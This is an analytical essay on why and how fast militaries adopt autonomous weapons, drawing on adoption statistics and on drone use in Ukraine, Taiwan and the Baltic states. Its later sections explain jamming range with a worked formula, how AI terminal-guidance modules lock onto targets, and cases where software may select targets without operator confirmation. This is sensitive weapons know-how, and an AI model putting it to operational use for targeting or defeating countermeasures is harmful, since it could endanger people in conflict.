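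Horowitz's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) lists ISIS, democracies and autocracies as candidates in its subtitle. He warned that a discussion limited to wealthy democracies could miss important trends. Earlier in the month the article was published, police in Dallas had attached an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it as a weapon. A person controlled the robot throughout, so it was not autonomous, but the case shows how easily an organisation without a weapons programme can improvise an armed robot.

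Austin Wyatt's doctoral thesis on Southeast Asia, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, applies adoption-capacity theory to autonomous weapons in much more detail. It assesses Indonesia and Singapore on five factors. Only one, the threats each country faces, is about need. The other four are the country's resources, its organisational capital, how receptive its public is, and whether its military can develop or copy the specialised methods that the weapons require.

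Indonesia has more than forty times as many people as Singapore, but Singapore is far richer per person and has a more advanced arms industry. We would expect Indonesia to be ahead if population size determined adoption, and Singapore to be ahead if money and technical skill did.

Wyatt also considers what the two countries could do besides adopt the weapons on a limited scale. They could develop countermeasures, balance against the countries that have the weapons, side with one of those countries or reassert their neutrality. The desperation hypothesis tends to leave out these options, but a frightened country might spend its money on jammers or look for an ally instead of building autonomous weapons.

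The thesis treats the demonstration point for autonomous weapons as still to come. Terminal guidance has arguably passed that point since the thesis was written, because both armies in Ukraine use it and other militaries have noticed. The same case is hard to make for weapons that choose their own targets, because no one can confirm much about the few reported uses. On Horowitz's theory, a capable military's hesitation is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that it lacks the ability to adopt such weapons.

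### Cheaper parts and software

Both of the barriers in Horowitz's theory have fallen since he published it. Ten years ago CNAS already expected simple armed drones to become available to virtually any state and many armed groups. It judged in its *Proliferated Drones* project that basic drone technology was too widespread to stop, but that the United States could still slow the spread of sensitive features such as stealth and advanced autonomy. That distinction is less useful now that some autonomous features run on commercial chips and free image-recognition software.

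Buying a finished drone has become easier too. CNAS counted 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023, including sales, leases and gifts. African countries received about two a year until 2019 and nearly thirteen a year after that. From 2018 onwards, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 per cent of those sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent.

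A low price does not guarantee quick adoption, however. Loitering munitions date from the late 1980s, but CNAS found that they attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. For about thirty years, most militaries that could have bought them did not. The theory predicts roughly this for a weapon that has not yet had its demonstration point.

How much autonomy reduces the organisational burden is harder to judge. An army that wants a thousand FPV pilots has to train a thousand people, but it can copy a working guidance program onto a thousand drones for almost nothing. Engineers still have to collect pictures of enemy vehicles, retrain the software when the enemy changes its camouflage and get each new version to the front. An army without such engineers can buy the module ready-made, but then it depends on the seller for updates. Autonomy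 thus reduces the training soldiers need but requires more work from a small technical staff, which only some weak actors have.

Money has not removed the organisational problem for rich militaries either. In the Carnegie Endowment paper on barriers to military AI, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, observes that the American military already uses AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions, but expects wider adoption to be harder, especially in physical autonomous systems.

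As both costs fall, the capacity hypothesis predicts a smaller difference in how quickly weak and strong militaries adopt autonomous weapons. If both became trivial, it would predict adoption at about the same time, and any remaining difference would have to come from something else, such as need, combat experience or the rules a military sets for itself.

To test this, researchers would need to know which militaries have adopted autonomy and when. A search for a cross-national study of this kind from 2025 or 2026 found none. Horowitz writes in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that militaries around the world are adopting AI rapidly, but this does not show which are ahead. *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, from December 2025, uses qualitative case studies to examine states outside the main competition between the major powers.

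The closest statistical work, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), studies public opinion. It uses an online survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026. It examines whether people view military uses of AI differently depending on how lethal and how automated those uses are, and what explains their support. This is relevant to Wyatt's factor of public receptiveness, but the survey doesn't measure adoption, and it leaves out Russia, Israel and Turkey.

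### Two centuries of adoption delays

Older weapons allow a more direct comparison of adoption speed. Hariri and Wingender recorded when states adopted each of 29 weapons, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, between 1816 and 2023. Their data are part of the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of statistics on wars and states. An update, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 weapons, including ballistic missiles.

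A country's delay in adopting a weapon is the time between the weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by that country. France was the first to adopt artillery with an effective recoil mechanism, in 1898, and Germany followed in 1904, so Germany's delay was six years. Hariri and Wingender compared 1,064 delays to see which countries adopted weapons faster. They left out armed drones, which are still spreading, and cases in which a country never adopted the weapon.

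The table shows how many years sooner a country with each feature adopted a new weapon. The first column of figures gives results for one feature at a time, the next holds the other four constant, and the last compares each country only with itself at other times. An asterisk marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Feature of the country | Alone | Other features held constant | Compared with itself |
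|---|---|---|---|
| Above-median material power | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1* |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3* |
| A neighbour adopted within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| At war within ten years | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3* | −0.2* |

Material power here combines population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, number of soldiers and military spending. Countries in the stronger half of the world adopted new weapons about seven years sooner than those in the weaker half, or nearly five years sooner after accounting for the other features. This is clear evidence against the idea that weak states generally adopt faster. Leaving out countries that never adopted a weapon probably makes the gap look smaller than it was, because many of those countries were small.

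On these figures, being strong and rich speeds adoption by 4.7 + 4.5 = 9.2 years, while being at war and having a neighbour with the weapon speeds it by 2.8 + 3.9 = 6.7 years. So a weak, poor country facing both dangers would still adopt, on average, about two and a half years after a strong, rich country facing neither. Given the margins of error, that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between weak countries that face these dangers and weak countries that don't is much more certain.

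The last column compares each country with itself over time, and power and wealth no longer show an effect there. Hariri and Wingender warn against concluding that they are unimportant. Countries seldom change their rank in power or wealth, so this comparison has little change to measure. Involvement in war and the presence of well-armed neighbours change more often, and both still show an effect. Hariri and Wingender conclude that these are the main influences on adoption in the short run.

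That conclusion is less secure because the supposed causes may have come after the adoption. A country counts as being at war if it fought at any time in the first ten years after the weapon appeared. It could have adopted the weapon in the second year and gone to war in the eighth, in which case the war could have caused the adoption only if the country expected it. Similarly, a neighbour that adopted the weapon in the ninth year may have been reacting to the country's adoption rather than prompting it.

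The data also measure each country's absolute strength, not its strength relative to its rivals. Hariri and Wingender don't calculate whether a country was weaker than its main rival when a new weapon appeared, although the Correlates of War project publishes the figures needed to do so, covering every state's power and who threatened or fought whom. Their measure of war treats the stronger and weaker sides the same, so it cannot show whether countries adopted weapons faster because they were outmatched or simply because they were fighting.

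## The case that fighting, not weakness, speeds adoption

Countries at war tend to adopt new weapons sooner. Building on this pattern, the combat-exposure hypothesis holds that fighting a capable enemy speeds adoption on both sides. War gives the stronger army as well as the weaker one real targets and data about them, quick feedback on what works, and political permission to try things that officials would block in peacetime. On this view, Ukraine took up drones with onboard autonomy because it was fighting Russia, and would have done much the same if the two armies had been equally strong.

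For fighting to speed adoption, the enemy has to be capable, because an army learns less from an easy war. If the enemy can't jam its radios, the army has little reason to put a computer in a drone that a pilot can fly by radio.

### What an army learns by fighting

Software that recognises vehicles has to learn from pictures of them. A peacetime army can photograph foreign tanks at parades and exercises, but it will have few pictures of the same tanks under netting, covered in improvised armour or half hidden by smoke. Ukraine's drones film such scenes every day. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone video, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Many of these are probably repeats or mistakes. Russian drones film Ukrainian vehicles too, so the stronger army can also collect this kind of data.

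Feedback also comes much faster in war. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, reports in *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine* that each side answers the other's jamming with technical updates, often within days. Engineers update a drone's software for as long as its hardware allows, and then the army replaces the drone. If an army tries one change a week, it gets 52 results in a year, which would take 26 years in a peacetime programme with two field trials a year.

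Peacetime development can also produce weapons that fail in a real war. The version of an American ground-launched guided bomb that first reached Ukraine was largely ineffective near the front because Russia was jamming the satellite navigation it relied on. IISS notes reports of the same problem with several Western drones. Rich and skilled companies made these weapons, but they had no enemy like Russia to test them against.

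War brings in new manufacturers too. Only about 10 per cent of the companies now making drones in Ukraine worked in that industry or a related one before 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Ukraine was already much weaker than Russia by then and had been fighting Russia's proxies in the Donbas region since 2014, but neither its weakness alone nor that smaller war had created most of the industry.

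Need still matters in this hypothesis, but a strong enemy can create it on both sides. Neither Russia nor Ukraine can safely fly piloted aircraft over the other's air defences, so both use drones for some strikes that jets would otherwise carry out. Russia has a much larger air force than Ukraine, so being the weaker side can't explain why it uses drones this way. A military that expects to control the air may use the same technology differently. In 2025 Israel sent small drones against Iran's air defences to clear the way for its piloted aircraft. A few weeks earlier, Ukraine had used similar drones to attack Russian bombers that its own aircraft could not reach.

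Combat would make r, the amount by which a weapon cuts the chance of defeat in the earlier decision rule, grow faster. If fighting raised its growth from one percentage point a year to ten, the threatened state in the earlier table would adopt after about two months instead of 1.75 years, and the secure state after four years instead of forty. The threatened state would still adopt first, but the gap would shrink from 38 years to less than four. The combat-exposure hypothesis can therefore be right even if weakness speeds adoption somewhat, as long as fighting speeds it much more.

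### Copying between enemies

Armies at war also learn from each other. IISS describes Ukraine's drone industry as a loose network of companies, volunteers and state bodies that invents quickly but makes drones of uneven quality. Russia's industry is more centralised. Ukrainians think this slows invention, but it helps Russia to standardise a design and produce it in large numbers. Russia partly makes up for its disadvantage by copying Ukrainian ideas. It also has more money for experiments, such as work on fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls through a thin glass cable. When enemies copy each other this quickly, having a weapon first gives less of an advantage.

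Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist school of international relations, argued in 1979 that states tend to copy the weapons and methods of the most successful states, because no higher authority protects them and those that fall behind their rivals suffer for it. Resende-Santos (2007) built on neorealism to explain why countries copy whole military systems, using the cases of Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all imitated the German army in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to a book review quoted on a history blog, Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Prussia's victory over France in 1870–71 made the three countries want to copy it, and each feared the other two.

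These cases only partly support the combat-exposure hypothesis, because none of the three countries had fought in the war that impressed them. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) likewise describes innovations spreading through demonstrations by the states that develop them and through cross-border social networks, and an army can learn in either way without fighting.

However, seeing that a weapon works is not enough for a state to acquire it. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, points out that vulnerable states have a reason to copy the leading powers but don't always do so promptly. Taliaferro explains this partly by a state's power to extract resources from its society, which is close to the capacity hypothesis.

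### Smaller wars as testing grounds

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang examine how military AI spreads beyond the armies that first use it in combat. They study "non-great-power conflict", meaning every war except those directly between great powers, so the war in Ukraine counts. They consider it "close to certain" that these wars, as testing grounds, speed the development and spread of military AI, but "genuinely open" whether this makes a war between great powers more likely.

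Their evidence for faster development comes mainly from Ukraine, where they say the war has cut development cycles from years to months. Their evidence that these weapons are spreading is the cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They cite an estimate that four-fifths of the key electronics in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised Russia as many as 12,000 workers to help make the Russian version of the Shahed, and lessons from the Shahed's use in Ukraine have shaped weapons that later reached the Houthis and Hezbollah.

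Kempkey and colleagues limit their claims of confidence to the direction of an effect, and they warn readers not to assume that a likely effect is large. They concede that much of today's spending on autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular small war. They also find that armed groups have so far gained human skill from war zones rather than knowledge of AI.

They are less sure that war makes governments careless about AI. Time pressure and scarce resources might lead a government to deploy a system before it is safe, but they call this "plausible but highly conditional", partly because armies also want weapons that behave predictably. This matters for political permission because a war could speed up testing and buying without persuading anyone to drop human approval.

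Their examples come from both sides of the war in Ukraine, as the combat-exposure hypothesis predicts. But they don't compare how fast weaker and stronger armies adopt these weapons, or armies at war and at peace, so their near-certainty doesn't extend to the claim that fighting speeds adoption more than weakness does.

### Why more cases like Ukraine would not help

The best-known weak adopters are also at war. Ukraine and the Houthis have both used large numbers of drones against stronger enemies, so either weakness or fighting could explain how quickly they adopted them. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Studying more weak armies at war wouldn't solve it, because we still wouldn't know how quickly weak armies adopt drones in peacetime.

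Comparing Ukraine before and after the invasion of February 2022 doesn't separate the two explanations either, because the invasion gave Ukraine combat data and feedback but also made defeat a much more immediate danger. The table shows what each hypothesis, in its simplest form, predicts for this comparison and several others.

| Case | Desperation | Capacity | Combat exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
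| Weaker side in a war | Adopts early, with few limits | Adopts late, unless it has money and skill | Adopts early |
| Stronger side in the same war | Adopts later, with more limits | Adopts first | Adopts at about the same time |
| One state before and after invasion | Speeds up as defeat becomes more likely | Changes little until its money or industry grows | Speeds up sharply once heavy fighting starts |
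| Weak, threatened state at peace | Adopts early | Depends on money, skill and access to sellers | Adopts slowly |
| Strong state at peace | Adopts slowly | Adopts early | Adopts slowly |

Weak, threatened states at peace are especially useful for separating the effect of fighting from that of weakness, because they have reason to fear defeat but no combat of their own to learn from. Taiwan faces China, and the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) face Russia. All four can buy Western weapons and have skilled engineers, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain a long delay in adopting autonomous weapons.

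### Taiwan

Taiwan had a weapon that probably counts as autonomous before the full-scale war in Ukraine began. Its state weapons institute showed the Chien Hsiang, a loitering munition similar to Israel's Harpy, at an arms show in 2017, according to Ethan Kessler's 2026 study of Taiwan's drone industry for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The Chien Hsiang has a passive seeker, which homes in on signals from the target, and it probably selects radars to attack much as the Harpy does. Taiwan therefore didn't need a war to develop this kind of autonomy. But it showed the weapon about 25 years after Israel had one, and it has bought few. In 2022 it planned to build 104 by 2025.

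Russia's invasion of Ukraine prompted Taiwan to seek cheap drones in large numbers, but it has been slow to get them. In 2022 the government set out to buy 3,200 military drones from Taiwanese companies by mid-2024. It missed that goal, and the defence ministry bought only about 1,000 in the first half of 2024. The government later raised its target to 48,750 by 2027, and then to 200,000. In May 2026 the opposition-controlled legislature passed a special defence budget with no money for Taiwanese-made drones.

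On 27 August the legislature passed a separate bill that allows NT$240 billion ($7.56 billion) of spending on drones and other unmanned vehicles (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026). The government had wanted one special budget to cover six years, but under the opposition's version it has to request the money every year. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* that this put the whole plan in doubt. A week later the cabinet proposed a supplementary budget of NT$145.7 billion for drones and missiles (Singsit, *Taiwan seeks $4.6bn supplementary defence budget for drones, missiles*, 2026).

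Taiwan got finished American drones sooner. It agreed to buy 291 Altius-600M loitering munitions from Anduril in a sale announced in June 2024. *Weekly Taiwan Arms Sales Tracker* (O'Connor, 2025) dates the first live-fire exercise to November 2025, seventeen months after the announcement. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, March 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order was complete by March 2026. Anduril says an operator still approves each of the Altius's targets.

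Taiwan is still developing more advanced onboard autonomy of its own. In February 2026 its military signed a contract to use technology from the American company Shield AI, according to Reuters' *Taiwan teams up with Shield AI to develop intelligent unmanned systems* (2026). Kessler reports that the weapons institute has tested the company's guidance software on the Ching Feng III, an anti-tank drone. Lawrence Chung reports in the South China Morning Post that a separate project, for drones that resist jamming and work without satellite navigation, runs until 2028.

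Some of these delays are typical of peacetime. For example, Taiwan restricts flight testing, which Kessler considers critical to developing military drones. The Teng Yun 2, a large reconnaissance drone, passed its final evaluation in May 2024, but the air force didn't order it straight away because it wanted better performance, according to Focus Taiwan. An army under attack would find it harder to wait for such improvements.

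Ukraine is much poorer than Taiwan, yet it builds millions of drones. Both countries are weaker than their adversaries, but only Ukraine is fighting a full-scale war. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan has to prepare for a blockade or a landing from the sea, where small short-range drones may be less useful. It also wants to avoid Chinese parts, which are hard to replace.

### The Baltic states

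The Baltic states have moved faster than Taiwan in some ways. In May 2023 Estonia announced an order for long-range Israeli loitering munitions worth more than €100 million, one of its most expensive defence purchases (Fiorenza 2023, Janes). Pictures released with the announcement showed the Harop and the Mini Harpy, both related to the Harpy, which attacks radars. Lithuania chose the American Switchblade 600, which can destroy tanks 40 kilometres away, according to Army Technology.

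Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, is the purchase that comes closest to a new autonomous weapon. Latvia announced its order in early October 2025, and Estonia ordered Blaze shortly after 27 November. Janes reports that both began receiving it in January 2026, so Estonia waited about two months at most. Latvia's defence minister called Blaze "fully autonomous" and said the buyers were the first in Europe to introduce such an interceptor, according to The Baltic Times' *Latvia, Estonia and Belgium receive first Blaze interceptor drones* (2026). In April 2026 Latvia approved another contract, with money from an EU defence fund, Defence Industry Europe reported.

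This is very quick for countries at peace, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The phrase "fully autonomous" comes from the manufacturer's own statement, published as LIAA's *Estonia, Latvia, and Belgium Take Delivery of BLAZE Interceptor Drones* (2026), and could mean only that the drone steers itself once an operator has approved the target. When the first batches arrived, a Latvian military centre still had to evaluate the system and decide how to integrate it. Blaze also attacks other drones, so governments have less reason to fear that it will kill the wrong person, which is also true of the automatic guns on warships.

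Belgium's purchase doesn't fit the desperation hypothesis well. Belgium has no border with Russia and is in much less danger than Latvia or Estonia, but it ordered €50 million worth of Blaze interceptors and received its first batch in the same month. The availability of a finished product seems to have mattered more than the level of danger the buyer faced.

The Baltic states also have some exposure to combat. Some of the long-range drones that Ukraine launches at Russia have entered their airspace, according to The Straits Times' *Baltic nations seek EU support to combat drones, Lithuania says* (2026). Baltic companies also learn from Ukraine's war. One Estonian company used Ukrainian feedback to design a drone-jamming gun, and another sent nearly 1,000 attack drones to Ukraine in 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonian firms race to build drones and countermeasures* (2026). Lithuania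 has agreed to produce drones jointly with Ukraine and share technology, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lithuania signs full Drone Deal, Latvia receives Ukrainian air defense experts*.

Euromaidan Press' *A slice of Estonia's new EU billions will buy drones* (2026) reports that Estonia is using part of a new EU defence loan to buy drones for Ukraine rather than for itself. This may be sensible even for a country that fears attack, because small drones go out of date so quickly that a large stock bought in peacetime could be useless by the time a war began.

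A lack of money has also held the Baltic states back. In October 2026 the European Commission rejected their request for €500 million for defence against drones, according to Via Baltica (2026). RFE/RL's *Baltic States Arm For Russian Threat As Leaked Letter Shows Growing Fears* describes delayed projects and uncertain funding. Fear of Russia has loosened some limits on weapons, since all three countries have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but it has not led them to produce drones on anything like Ukraine's scale.

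### How far this favours combat exposure

Taiwan and the Baltic states provide moderate evidence that combat exposure, rather than desperation, explains mass adoption. All four are threatened and have bought loitering munitions or are developing smarter drones, but none is known to use terminal guidance as widely as the armies in Ukraine. The evidence is much weaker for autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because Taiwan built the Chien Hsiang without being at war and Estonia may have bought a similar weapon.

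A supporter of the desperation hypothesis could reply that these countries are threatened but not yet desperate. Taiwan hopes for American help, and the Baltic states belong to NATO. Kessler cites a survey in which only 6 per cent of Taiwanese and 13 per cent of American experts thought China's military goals for 2027 would affect a decision to quarantine, blockade or invade Taiwan.

This reply is hard to dismiss because slow adoption in peacetime is not enough to tell whether the cause is a low chance of war or a lack of combat experience. Under the decision rule, a state at peace has to multiply a weapon's expected benefit by the chance of war. If the threatened state in the earlier table puts that chance at 10 per cent, it adopts after 17.5 years instead of 1.75. The delay would be the same if war were certain but the weapon improved ten times more slowly for lack of combat experience.

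The stronger side in a war is a better test of whether fighting speeds adoption, because it gets the combat experience with less risk of losing everything. Russia adopted onboard autonomy at roughly the same time as Ukraine, which is evidence that combat exposure speeds adoption, unless Russia's leaders also believe they are losing.

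## How jamming pushes weapons toward onboard autonomy

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones on a huge scale, which gives both armies a reason to want onboard autonomy. A jammer near the target can drown out the radio signal to an ordinary FPV drone, so the pilot loses control just before the strike. Terminal guidance lets the drone steer itself the rest of the way. IISS considers Ukraine arguably the most contested place in the world for radio signals, with jammers in fixed positions, on vehicles, in aircraft and in soldiers' packs.

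### Why the link fails near the target

An FPV drone uses two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video it sends back. The textbook *EW 102* explains that jamming affects only receivers, so an enemy has to overpower the command signal at the drone or the video signal at the pilot's ground station.

Russian units jam in two ways, according to CSIS. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and large ones with powerful generators disrupt much wider areas. The portable jammers can be weak because they are so close to the attacking drone. A simple formula shows how much this helps them:

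jamming ÷ control signal = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (distance to transmitter ÷ distance to jammer)²

Both distances are measured from the drone, and "transmitter" refers to the pilot's. If the result is above 1, the jamming is stronger than the commands. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of teaching slides, inverts the ratio and adds terms for how well each antenna concentrates its signal.

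Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from an enemy truck carrying a jammer. The jammer spreads its power over many frequencies, so it puts only a thousandth as much power into the drone's channel as the pilot's transmitter does. The table shows what happens as the drone flies straight from the pilot to the truck.

| Drone to truck | Drone to pilot | Jamming ÷ control signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 5 km | 0.001 |
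| 1 km | 9 km | 0.08 |
| 300 m | 9.7 km | 1.05 |
| 100 m | 9.9 km | 9.8 |

The jamming overpowers the pilot's signal about 307 metres from the truck. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in 11 seconds. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 120 metres in that time, so a drone that keeps flying straight will probably miss it. Because the formula squares the distances, a jammer ten times as powerful would reach only about three times as far, to 909 metres.

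The formula assumes that both signals travel through open air, the two antennas are equally good, and the jammer covers the right frequency. The example also assumes that the link fails as soon as the jamming is stronger than the signal, but some receivers tolerate much stronger jamming. In one of the Air Force Academy's exercises, a missile's control link holds until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the signal.

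Flying close to the ground weakens the pilot's link to the drone. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022) explains that a signal between low antennas can weaken with the fourth power of distance, rather than the square, once it has travelled more than about a kilometre. This weakens the distant pilot's signal much more than the nearby jammer's, so the link could fail earlier than in the example. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal when the drone descends, even without jamming.

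Jamming may cut off the pilot's commands before it cuts off the drone's video. In the example, the jammer is about as far from the pilot's receiver as the drone is, so distance gives it no advantage there. If the drone transmits as powerfully as the pilot does, the pilot may still see clear video from a drone that no longer responds.

### How a drone steers itself

Jamming also cuts off satellite navigation, which is often unusable near the front. A pilot who can see the ground on video may not need it, but a drone that has to find its own way needs it or a substitute. One substitute is visual navigation, in which the onboard computer compares camera images with stored satellite pictures to work out where the drone is. Cruise missiles have used similar methods for decades, and better hardware and software have made these methods practical for small, cheap drones. IISS reports that these systems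 still have trouble at low altitude and where the terrain has changed, as it often does in a war.

A drone can also estimate its own movement from how the ground shifts between video frames. Skydio, an American maker of reconnaissance drones, told CSIS that its version at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera picked up too few distinct features above that height. The company has since extended the limit to 300 metres. Ukraine's long-range drones rely heavily on visual navigation because they must cross a strip of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border.

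Near the target, recognition software detects objects in the video, classifies them as tanks, trucks or people, and tracks them from frame to frame. Its range matters because the pilot must mark the target before jamming cuts the link. When software could recognise a vehicle only from 300 metres, the pilot had to do this just as the link was about to fail. CSIS now gives an average range in combat of one kilometre, which leaves the pilot about 25 seconds to spare. That average may partly reflect sellers' figures, because CSIS relied on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers and lists the same range for a module made by one of those manufacturers, ZIR System.

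After finding a target, the pilot has the drone lock on to it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its module does this. The pilot flips a switch when a truck appears in the middle of the picture, and a red square closes around the truck. One program then follows the truck while another flies the drone into it. The module costs about $50 to $100. Another common module, the VGI-9, also has a simpler mode that can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed a jammed area on the way to its target, but this mode can't follow a moving truck.

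According to the Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), jamming is forcing the use of AI drones in Ukraine, but pilots still fly them by hand until software takes over for the last stretch.

### When keeping a target becomes choosing one

Some terminal guidance does slightly more than track the target a pilot has marked. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described such software to Pavlov and Hunder (2025) in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report. The software is trained to recognise cars and motorcycles, and if Mex marks a point some way from a car, it moves the aim to the car. This only corrects his aim when there is one car in view, but if there were three, the software would have to pick one. The Pentagon's directive might still treat the three cars as a group that the pilot had selected.

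Ukraine's "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front, come closer to selecting targets without an operator. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* relays the defence ministry's account of how they work. An operator controls the drone until it reaches a designated area, where the onboard computer takes over navigation and targeting. The software searches the video for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on what it recognises and steers the drone into a dive.

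If no operator has to confirm the marker, the software chooses the target, and the drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The ministry does not mention operator confirmation in its account, although Ukraine's official rule requires it.

The kind of autonomy an army needs depends on how far the jamming reaches. If a truck carries a jammer with a 300-metre bubble, the pilot can mark the truck from outside the bubble, and the software only has to keep tracking it. If jamming covers the whole area, nobody can mark a target after the drone arrives. The army then has to give up the strike, find another way to keep the link, or let the software choose the target. Wide-area jamming therefore creates much more pressure for autonomous weapons than a small jammer does.

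### How much terminal guidance helps

CSIS reports the largest improvement, finding that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times as likely to succeed. It says the success rate rises from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. These figures don't quite agree, because the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, imply a fivefold increase. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots. CSIS reports that they succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand, so the same software would only about double their success rate.

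CSIS bases these rates on agreement among several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, which is weaker evidence than a count of flights. Some companies in the study sell guidance modules. The 80 per cent figure may also have been in circulation already. According to Nover's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, and predicted that the new drones could reach 80 per cent.

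Success rates also depend on which missions people count. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, published his team's results in War on the Rocks. The drones hit their intended targets on 43 per cent of flights. When Jajcay included missions that the team had declined because of weather, technical problems or jamming, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. A 75 per cent success rate would be three times 25 per cent, but less than twice 43 per cent. Comparing it with the lower rate would be fair only if the 75 per cent also included declined missions.

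Where a unit tests its drones could matter just as much. The commander of Ukraine's Achilles regiment says in Ukrinform's *Ukraine to have more fiber-optic drones by summer-end* that about 30 per cent of ordinary FPV drones reach their targets, but 60 to 70 per cent do where enemy jamming is moderate. A unit that tried guidance modules only in those less heavily jammed areas could double its success rate even if the modules did nothing.

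The overall hit rate will also understate how much the modules help if pilots save them for difficult shots. Mex told Reuters about one such shot, a strike from 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. But this is one pilot's memory of one strike, and people in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement.

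The Achilles commander's figures are a rough check on CSIS's. If success doubles when heavy jamming becomes moderate, a module that overcame jamming completely should at least double it in the worst areas. A fivefold gain would require some other benefit, which is possible because terminal guidance also helps with problems unrelated to jamming. CSIS mentions radio link delays of two to three seconds, which make a fast vehicle hard to hit, and pilots' mistakes under stress. However, a hit may not destroy the target. Operators expect the current systems to hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

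RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites an assessment by outside analysts that middle-strike drones, which have ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres, struck Russian logistics vehicles 130 times in May 2026. This is good evidence that the drones can hit vehicles far behind the front, but their success rate can't be calculated without the number of launches.

### Other ways to keep control

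An army can defeat jamming without autonomy by using fibre-optic drones, which have no radio link to jam. The pilot can keep watching and steering until impact, so no decision has to be handed to software. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), fibre-optic models now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

The National Guard's switch to cable makes it hard to accept the strongest claims for AI guidance. The journalist David Axe writes that widespread adoption of the technology "largely solved" Ukraine's jamming problem. His *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for middle-strike drones. If software had solved the problem for short-range drones, the Guard would have had little reason to move most of its fleet to cable.

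The National Guard may not be typical of Ukraine's forces. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine depends much less on fibre-optic cable than Russia does. Even so, Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). By April 2026, it had already supplied more than 92 per cent as many that year. At that pace it would supply over a million a year, about a quarter of the four million drones Scharre says Ukraine makes. In 2024, by comparison, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones.

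Russia has also invested heavily in fibre-optic drones. The maker of one, the Knyaz Vandal, claims that Russia produces as many as 50,000 a month, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). In November 2026 a Ukrainian presidential adviser said that Russia had increased its use of fibre-optic Molniya drones with a range of up to 30 kilometres, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

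Fibre-optic cable has drawbacks that can make software more attractive. A 50-kilometre spool costs about $2,500, up from about $300, according to the Kyiv Independent, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. A guidance module costs a small fraction of the price of that spool. Both armies also import most of their cable from China. Fibre-optic drones face countermeasures too. *'Smart Barbed Wire'*, by Chapple, reports that Ukraine now has a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables.

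Armies can also improve the radio link, for example by frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch channels together in an order the enemy doesn't know. SINCGARS, an American military radio, hops 111 times a second. A jammer that can't follow the hops has to spread its power across more channels. If that cut its power in each channel to a hundredth, the 307-metre bubble in the earlier example would shrink to about 32 metres. But some jammers listen for a signal and then jam it, so hopping doesn't always help this much.

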